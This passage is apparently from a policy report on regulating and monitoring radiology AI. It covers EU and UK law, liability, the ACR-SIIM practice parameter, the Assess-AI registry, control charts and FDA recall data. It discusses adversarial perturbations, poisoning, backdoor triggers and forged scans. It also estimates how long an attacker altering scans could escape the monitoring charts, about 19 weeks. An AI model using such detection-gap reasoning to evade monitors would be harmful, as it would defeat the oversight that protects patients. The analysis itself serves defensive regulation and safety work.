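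Some software on sale has had no such review. Under the law before the MDR, manufacturers could often put diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves. The transition period for older products ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the device's risk class and other conditions.

An annex to the MDR requires manufacturers to manage information-security risks and to specify the protection against unauthorised access that their software needs. But it doesn't name any attack on a model, and a company could meet these requirements with encryption and passwords alone.

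### What a manufacturer would have to show

A company launching a pneumothorax detector in 2029 would need to state the detector's sensitivity and specificity in the instructions, along with foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, also calls for documented error rates and limits, robustness tests under difficult conditions, and cybersecurity tests. A serious submission would include test results on images with altered pixels and on patients without chest drains, a record of where the training images came from, and the results of a search for backdoor triggers.

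The Act doesn't specify how large a pixel change the detector must withstand or how many errors are acceptable. One company could test at 1/255 and report 90% sensitivity, while another tested at 4/255 and reported 75%. The second product might be safer despite its lower reported sensitivity. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. This work would need to address shortcomings that Nolte and colleagues find in the provisions.

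Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. These standards are late, which lawmakers gave as one reason when they delayed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Without a standard, the company and its notified body have to agree on what is "appropriate", and different notified bodies may accept different tests.

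The company would show its evidence to the notified body that assesses it under the MDR, as part of the same procedure. The AI Act lets that body obtain the training and test data where relevant, and run its own tests if the company's are inadequate. If other means fail, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. With the parameters, an assessor could run projected gradient descent or search for a backdoor trigger.

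There may be few assessors ready to use these powers. The Digital Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body can be designated to assess, with separate codes for image-processing systems and generative AI. A body qualified to assess a pneumothorax detector may therefore not be qualified to assess a vision-language model that writes reports.

### When the duties apply

The AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to August 2028. In its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the industry association MedTech Europe describes a delay from August 2026, but that was the original date for other high-risk systems.

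| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on complying with the AI Act and product laws together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules limiting duties that overlap |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 and the other high-risk duties start for medical devices |
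| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same 2028 date for Article 15 itself.

A company that sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It might therefore leave a vulnerable model unchanged, because retraining it to resist attacks could count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply. The 2030 deadline would limit this for public authorities, though it is debatable whether every public hospital is one.

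The rules on overlapping duties could also weaken Article 15. The Commission may limit Article 15 for devices where the MDR gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. At present, the Commission would struggle to show equal protection against data poisoning or adversarial examples, which the MDR doesn't mention.

### The dispute over moving devices out

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Almost none of those duties apply directly to products covered by Section B, so the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the product laws themselves. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B.

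In the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A to Section B. In an April paper, the Council of the EU (2026) reported no support among national governments for "such a radical change". The Council's position prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledged, and the final law moved only machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) therefore advised that AI-enabled devices remain high-risk.

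The Commission's original proposal is still pending because it belongs to a separate revision of the MDR. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) says that several governments support limiting the AI Act for devices, though some want firmer powers to set AI requirements under the MDR. Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree, so medical devices remain in Section A as of early December 2026.

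Manufacturers argue that two overlapping sets of rules add cost without adding safety. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* proposes that the notified bodies that already know the products handle AI requirements within the MDR assessment. The association says it wants to keep the AI-specific duties. The cost argument has some force, because about 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and the Commission's evaluation found that the costs of complying with device law were often disproportionate. Patients also lose if a company withdraws a useful product.

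Some clinicians share the concern. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) calls software certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive". But its complaint is about the MDR, so moving more requirements into the MDR wouldn't solve it.

Opponents reply that the change would remove protections that device law doesn't provide. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. The German Medical Association (2026) generally supports simplifying the MDR, but points out that the regulation has no concept of a "deployer", the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, including hospitals, to assign human oversight, monitor the system and check input data that they control. Under the Commission's proposal,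 these duties would no longer apply to medical AI.

The association also objects that the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when writing new rules for devices. It wants the MDR itself to require human oversight, and it wants no change until replacement rules are in force. Its concern about oversight is especially relevant to software that clears mammograms on its own, because radiologists can't override a result on a scan they haven't been asked to read.

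The opponents have the better case on manipulated scans. Much of the duplication concerns risk management and quality systems, which the AI Act already lets companies combine with their MDR equivalents. The same notified body assesses both sets of requirements in one procedure. The main losses would be the AI Act's naming of specific attacks, the assessor's access to the model, and the hospital's duties, none of which has an MDR counterpart. Manufacturers could answer this objection by supporting a revised MDR that copies those provisions in full.

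### Reporting a serious incident

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and within two days if it threatens public health. Indirect harm counts, such as when a missed cancer delays treatment. For medical devices, the AI Act requires a separate report only when an incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model repeatedly missed disease in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report it under both laws.

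This system depends on someone recognising that the device failed. A later review could reveal a collapsed lung that an adversarial perturbation hid from the software. But if a forger has erased a tumour from the image, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has an obvious malfunction to report.

The proposed revision of the MDR would help in one respect, because a new Article 87a would require device manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as manufacturers of other digital products already must. The German Medical Association fully supports the article. The duty wouldn't depend on proof that a patient had been harmed, but a manufacturer might dispute whether a model's weakness to pixel changes counts as a vulnerability.

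### Who pays for harm from an altered scan

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed.

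Adversarial perturbations would pose the greatest legal risk to a manufacturer. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when judging whether a product is defective. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 15 applies, a company that had never tested its model against such attacks would have a weak case. It couldn't reduce its liability just because a third party had carried out the attack. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the danger, since researchers published attacks on chest X-ray models in 2018.

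The patient could still lose on causation. If a radiologist also read the scan and missed a visible collapsed lung, the manufacturer might argue that the radiologist's mistake caused the harm. The evidence on automation bias would help the patient counter that argument.

If an attacker forged a tumour in a scan, a claim against the AI manufacturer would probably fail because the software read the image correctly. The hospital might be liable under national law for leaving its network unprotected, but the patient would usually have to prove that its security was careless. The hospital could argue that many others also leave encryption off, though a court could still find this careless. The patient could also sue the PACS supplier if its product couldn't encrypt scans.

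Some patients would be able to claim only against the forger, whom the police might never find. This could happen if an insider with a valid login attacked a well-protected hospital. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, including claims against organisations that use it, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control, for example by retraining it on local scans, can also be liable as the manufacturer of the modified product.

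The Commission has proposed deleting the MDR's requirement that manufacturers have enough financial cover for possible claims. Without that cover, a patient could win a claim against a company that has no money to pay it. The German Medical Association objects to the proposal, citing the scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP. Women in France received compensation because French law required insurance, but that insurance didn't cover women elsewhere. The association also wants to keep the MDR rule that makes a foreign manufacturer's EU representative jointly liable. Losing this rule may matter less than the association fears, because the new directive also allows claims against importers and representatives.

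### The United Kingdom

Device law in Great Britain has no counterpart to Article 15. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which Britain based on the EU directives that the MDR later replaced. Under these rules, some diagnostic software falls into class I, so its manufacturer can certify it without outside assessment. Software in higher classes needs a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so many products reach NHS hospitals after a European assessment. If the EU weakened that assessment, the change would also affect British patients.

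Since June 2025, Britain has required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively after sale and report most serious incidents within 15 days. NHS standards in England also require the supplier and the hospital to manage the clinical risks of health software. The hospital therefore has a duty somewhat like that of a deployer under the AI Act, but the standards don't set a test for altered scans.

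British product liability law still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't clearly cover software that a hospital downloads or uses through the cloud. A patient harmed when a manipulated input causes an AI system to make an error could therefore find it harder to claim against the manufacturer than a patient in the EU would. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025.

The MHRA has used a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, to work out what evidence it should ask for. In the sandbox, companies try out products and test methods with the regulator before the rules are settled. The programme started in 2024, and its first five technologies included Philips software that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report and a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI in hospitals. The pilot looked at errors in generated text, how to explain an AI's output to clinicians,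 and monitoring after deployment. A reliable way to count invented findings in draft reports would also help testers measure the effect of a hidden instruction or a false earlier report. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and lessons from a few volunteers can't replace a requirement that applies to every manufacturer.

On 10 September 2026, the MHRA published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which makes recommendations for a future regulatory framework. The recommendations are not law, and the government would have to change the 2002 regulations before it could hold manufacturers to a robustness duty like the EU's.

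## Monitoring after deployment: the ACR-SIIM practice parameter and the Assess-AI registry

Regulators learn about faults in products already on the market mainly from manufacturers and hospitals. In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology approved recommendations on how imaging departments should choose, test and monitor AI. The College wrote them with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which called them the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI (SIIM, 2026). The College also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. The recommendations and the registry should help hospitals notice when a product becomes less accurate, but they offer little protection against a single altered scan.

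### The practice parameter

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers software that detects, characterises, triages or measures findings, as well as generative AI tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. It leaves out AI built into scanners. It is guidance, and its preamble says practice parameters don't set a legal standard of care.

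Each practice should have a governance group that oversees AI tools from selection to retirement. At least one member must be a physician who can read the scans without the AI. The others come from fields such as IT, medical physics, data science and law. A clinician who wants a new tool presents the case to the group but shouldn't be a member of it, and a developer shouldn't help decide whether to deploy its own model.

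The practice should also keep an inventory of every AI model in use, with its version, intended purpose, test results and monitoring data. The inventory includes the routing rules that determine which scans each model receives, so staff can check whether a scan with no AI result should have had one.

The wording is weaker on several safeguards that matter after deployment:

| Safeguard | What the adopted text provides |
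|---|---|
| Tracking performance | Practices should do it |
| Recording how often radiologists override the AI | Practices "may" do it |
| Checking for drift | Mentioned only as a concern with foundation models |
| Switching a tool off | The governance group oversees "sunsetting", with no rule for an emergency stop |
| Encrypting data in transit and in storage | Practices should do it |
| Multifactor login | Practices should use it when feasible |
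| Manipulated inputs | Not mentioned |

When the American College of Radiology announced the approval, it said the parameter guides sites to monitor for drift and "define stop rules", but the adopted text contains no stop rules. A hospital that follows it could still have nobody with clear authority to turn off a failing triage tool at night. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, does advise departments to decide in advance which events should lead them to reassess or suspend a tool. One workable rule would let the radiologist on duty suspend a tool but allow only the governance group to restart it.

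The security advice also includes limiting access to approved networks, devices and users, and logging the data that AI tools access. But it doesn't include verifying digital signatures, testing for adversarial perturbations or looking for instructions hidden in images. Making the override log optional is a particular weakness. If an adversarial perturbation hides a tumour from the AI but not from the radiologist, the disagreement between them may be the only trace of the attack.

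### Local acceptance testing

In local acceptance testing, a hospital checks a product on its own scans before full use. Under the practice parameter, the practice agrees on acceptable performance beforehand, including for relevant patient groups. It can run the test on a system separate from patient care, or give the tool to a few radiologists first. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends both, first testing on stored scans and then running a limited trial. The hospital platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) first runs each model in silent mode, similar to the shadow mode at some English trusts.

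The parameter doesn't specify how many scans to test, and for rare diseases the number has to be large. If 1% of patients have the disease, 1,000 consecutive scans include only about ten diseased patients. If the software flags nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it flags 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 82% to 95%, but collecting 100 diseased patients would take about 10,000 consecutive scans. A hospital can collect them faster by searching old reports for known cases, but that search finds only cases a radiologist caught, so the test will contain too few subtle ones.

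The result also applies only to the version tested. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. The practice parameter advises manufacturers to warn customers before installing a new version, which gives the hospital a chance to repeat the test. A hospital that keeps the test scans could also run altered copies of them during the repeat test, with little extra work.

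### How Assess-AI compares the AI with the report

Assess-AI opened in late 2024. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site sends details of the scan and equipment, the AI's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. The site removes identifying information first, except for the date of the scan. Sites don't send the images, so the registry can't be used to check them for tampering.

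A commercial language model reads each report and answers a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull. The registry stores the answer, "positive" or "negative", and compares it with the AI's result. The College calls this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that language models can hallucinate. Even a small error rate matters when a disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients had the disease and the language model misread 1% of their reports, it would create as many wrong labels as there are patients with the disease.

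Each month, the registry updates each site's concordance, the share of scans on which the AI and the radiology report agree. A site can compare its rate with the national rate and its 95% confidence interval (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). If disagreements increase, staff can download a list of them, match it to their own patients inside the hospital's firewall and look for the cause. They may find that the increase began with a new scanner or thinner CT slices, a pattern that a radiologist reading one scan at a time might miss.

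A site may fall outside the national interval by chance, because the interval shows the uncertainty in the national rate and not the random variation at one hospital, which is much larger when that hospital has sent few scans. The comparison can also miss a real problem. If an update made the same product worse everywhere, the national rate would fall too, and a site could stay inside the interval.

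A more basic difficulty is that the radiologist has often seen the AI's result before writing the report that the registry compares it with. Suppose ten patients have the disease and the AI flags seven. If the radiologists find the other three, the registry data correctly show a sensitivity of 70%. If automation bias leads them to overlook two of those three, the reports identify only eight diseased patients, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be seven out of eight, or about 88%. Greater deference to the AI therefore makes its measured performance look better. If the software also drafts the report, the registry would partly be comparing the AI with its own text.

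A hospital can get a more independent answer by having a second radiologist read a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the AI's result or the first report. This finds few cases, though. In a department with 1,000 scans and three AI misses a week, a 5% sample of the unflagged scans would include a missed patient about once every seven weeks. The College is also working on better reference standards that draw on electronic health records, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

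The registry is still small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected to it and dozens more were joining. The registry covers about a dozen uses, including detecting collapsed lungs, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks.

### How long a drop in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 patients' scans a week, and ten of those patients have the disease. At 90% sensitivity, the AI misses one of the ten each week. After a change of scanner, its sensitivity falls to 70% and it misses three. Suppose also that the radiologists find every patient the AI misses, and that someone counts these misses each week.

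A control chart plots the weekly count against a limit that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. The number of misses approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the mean:

1 + 3 × √1 = 4

The chart therefore raises an alarm when a week has five or more misses. With an average of one miss a week, that happens in 0.37% of weeks, or about once every five years. With an average of three, it happens in 18.5% of weeks, so the hospital would wait an average of 5.4 weeks (1/0.185) for an alarm, and more than 11 weeks about one time in ten.

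A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up evidence from week to week. One version keeps a running total S, adds each week's misses x, subtracts 2, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2)

It raises an alarm when S reaches 4. If four consecutive weeks have 3, 4, 1 and 4 misses, S goes from 1 to 3 to 2 to 4, triggering the alarm even though no week had five misses. The average wait is 4.4 weeks, and false alarms occur about once every ten years.

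These waits get much longer if the hospital has poorer data. The table uses the ordinary chart unless noted, and assumes the AI has 90% specificity.

| What the hospital counts | Weekly average before | Weekly average after | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI miss | 1 | 3 | 5.4 weeks |
| Every AI miss, on a CUSUM chart | 1 | 3 | 4.4 weeks |
| AI misses, after radiologists start to overlook half of them | 1 | 1.5 | 54 weeks |
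| All disagreements between the AI and the report | 100 | 102 | Over 5 years |

In the last row, the extra misses are hard to detect among 99 false alarms a week, and concordance falls only from 90.0% to 89.8%. A hospital should therefore chart missed disease separately from false alarms. A smaller hospital with 200 scans a week would wait longer, about 27 weeks on average, because it would need five weeks to collect the same data. Pooling data through a registry could help.

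One altered scan would not show up on any of these charts. It would add one miss to one week, and about a quarter of ordinary weeks have two or more misses. Over a year, the AI would flag 467 of 520 diseased patients instead of 468. An attacker who hid one more diseased patient from the AI every week could continue for an average of 19 weeks before the ordinary chart raised an alarm. If the attacker erased the disease from the image, the radiologist would agree with the AI and nobody would record a miss.

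To find one altered scan, staff have to investigate individual cases. Whenever a radiologist finds an obvious and dangerous abnormality that the AI missed, someone could compare the file the AI received with the original from the scanner. At three misses a week, the work is manageable.

### Checks on inputs, scores and outcomes

The simplest check on inputs is to count them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 of its own imaging tools more than 10,000 times a week. Two of the tools dropped to zero runs. In one case, staff had changed the text description of an MRI series, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the technical systems had broken the route, and the clinic retired the tool because it already had an alternative. Before it set up this monitoring, the team often learned of missing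 results from the radiologists waiting for them.

Another Mayo tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on scans from new photon-counting CT machines. The failures seemed unrelated until an annual review traced them to large images and thin slices. Staff had to outline the arteries by hand after each crash, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped routing such scans to the tool and began developing a new model.

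These are good results for fairly simple checks, but in each case the software visibly produced no output. Most of the Mayo tools outline organs or process images, so the study provides little evidence about software that runs normally but misses a cancer. A weekly count also would not reveal a single scan that someone had diverted by editing its header.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for unusual images. Their system comes from Newton's Tree, the company whose monitoring service took part in the MHRA's AI Airlock, and several of the researchers work there. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images at two NHS trusts to simulate live use. At one trust, a separate network turned each of 898 X-rays into a list of numbers, which the team reduced to 27 standardised scores, z₁ to z₂₇. The system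 then measured how far each X-ray was from the average, in essence by adding up the squares:

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

It flagged 78 X-rays, or 8.7%. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality problems, mostly poor positioning, implants or artefacts. But they had set the threshold so that about a tenth of the images would exceed it, which guaranteed a share close to 10%. A department with 1,000 X-rays a week would have about 87 flags to review. The team didn't test any manipulated images. An adversarial perturbation might stand out in these numbers, but a small forged nodule in an otherwise ordinary X-ray might not.

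An unusual input also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model outside radiology that predicts hospital admissions. In 2023, monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. The shift posed little danger because the model gave that test little weight, but the same shift in a more important value could have distorted the predictions.

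Checks on scores look for changes in how often the AI flags each finding. Luis and colleagues estimated how often each product should flag a finding, given the patient's age and sex, and used CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. The charts signalled four changes, such as one product reporting a mass in the centre of the chest too often. The team ran separate charts for increases and decreases in each finding and did not correct for the number of charts. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would be expected to produce four signals by chance.

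Score checks don't require a confirmed diagnosis, so they can run on the day of the scan. They can reveal a broken update that makes the AI flag far more or fewer patients, but they are poor at detecting when the AI misses a rare disease. In the worked example, the drop in sensitivity lowers the number of flags only from 108 to 106 a week, which is well within the ordinary variation of about ten either way.

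The same study tracked how often readers accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Agreement stayed near 72% at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the team's statistical model. The readers there, who were trainees fitting the sessions around clinical work, may have started to defer to the AI, or they may have learned when it was right. Without confirmed diagnoses, there is no way to tell which. With only four readers at each trust, the difference justifies further study but does not support a conclusion about trainees.

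Outcome checks compare the AI's answer with a biopsy, a later scan or a diagnosis in the patient's record. They are the best measure of whether the software misses disease, and the only one of the three checks that could reveal an erased tumour. They are also the slowest. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer may not appear for two years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that methods of this kind depend on labelled data and so suit scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring. A hospital therefore needs input checks to catch broken connections within days, score checks to catch sudden changes in behaviour, and outcome audits to find missed disease.

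### Adverse-event reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to 823 cleared AI devices. Two products outside radiology, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of them. The FDA's product code for radiology triage software, QAS, has only two reports.

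Such low numbers are a poor measure of safety, because nobody knows how many scans the software read or how many errors went unreported. The reports are also incomplete. All 943 lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with about 22% of reports for medical devices in general. Both reports in the "death" category describe deaths apparently unrelated to the device. In another case, software that analyses blood flow to the heart gave a false all-clear to a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

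The reporting rules also don't suit errors that only become visible across many patients. Software with 90% sensitivity will miss one diseased patient in ten even when it works as designed, so a doctor who finds a miss has no obvious malfunction to report. In the worked example, none of the three weekly misses would look different from the one the hospital expected. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on changes to training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results, for instance by trying adversarial attacks. That would be one of the few ways evidence about manipulated inputs could reach the FDA after a product is on sale.

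Other collections of reports have similar limits. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but that is a share of reports, not patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), including 30 of the 692 radiology devices (4.3%). Half of the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation.

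| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold on its own | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |

Most of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, so many of the faults may have had nothing to do with the AI. The large raw difference between devices with and without a clinical study shrank once the team accounted for other characteristics. Devices with no information about a study then had 1.39 times the recall risk, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference. The most common reported problems among recalled devices were in how people used them, followed by faults in the software and in its output.

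Recalls also undercount failures, because a manufacturer can't act on a fault until someone notices it. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching problem report in either MAUDE or a database of safety notices from 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but an analyst relying on those databases would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

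### No publicly confirmed attack

As of early December 2026, no regulator, hospital or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate attack on radiology AI in clinical use. Babic et al. and Ren et al. don't describe one, nor do Abtahi et al. in their review of data poisoning. The known incidents are ransomware, exposed passwords and ordinary faults such as misrouted scans.

This record is better evidence against some attacks than others. An extortionist who corrupted scans would have to tell the hospital to get paid, so a large attack of that kind would probably have become public. Someone who altered one patient's scan would want to keep it secret. Adverse-event reports, recalls and concordance figures all depend on somebody noticing an error, which a successful forgery prevents.

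Confirming an attack would also require records that many hospitals may not keep. Investigators would need the original image, the file that the AI received, the AI's answer and the software version. The PACS-AI platform logs the inputs, outputs, time and version for every scan it processes. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the monitoring system deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the team collected one trust's data too late to analyse the AI's inputs or scores there. If an attacker hid a patient's cancer from the AI and doctors found it a year later, a hospital with the same limit could not check what the AI had received.
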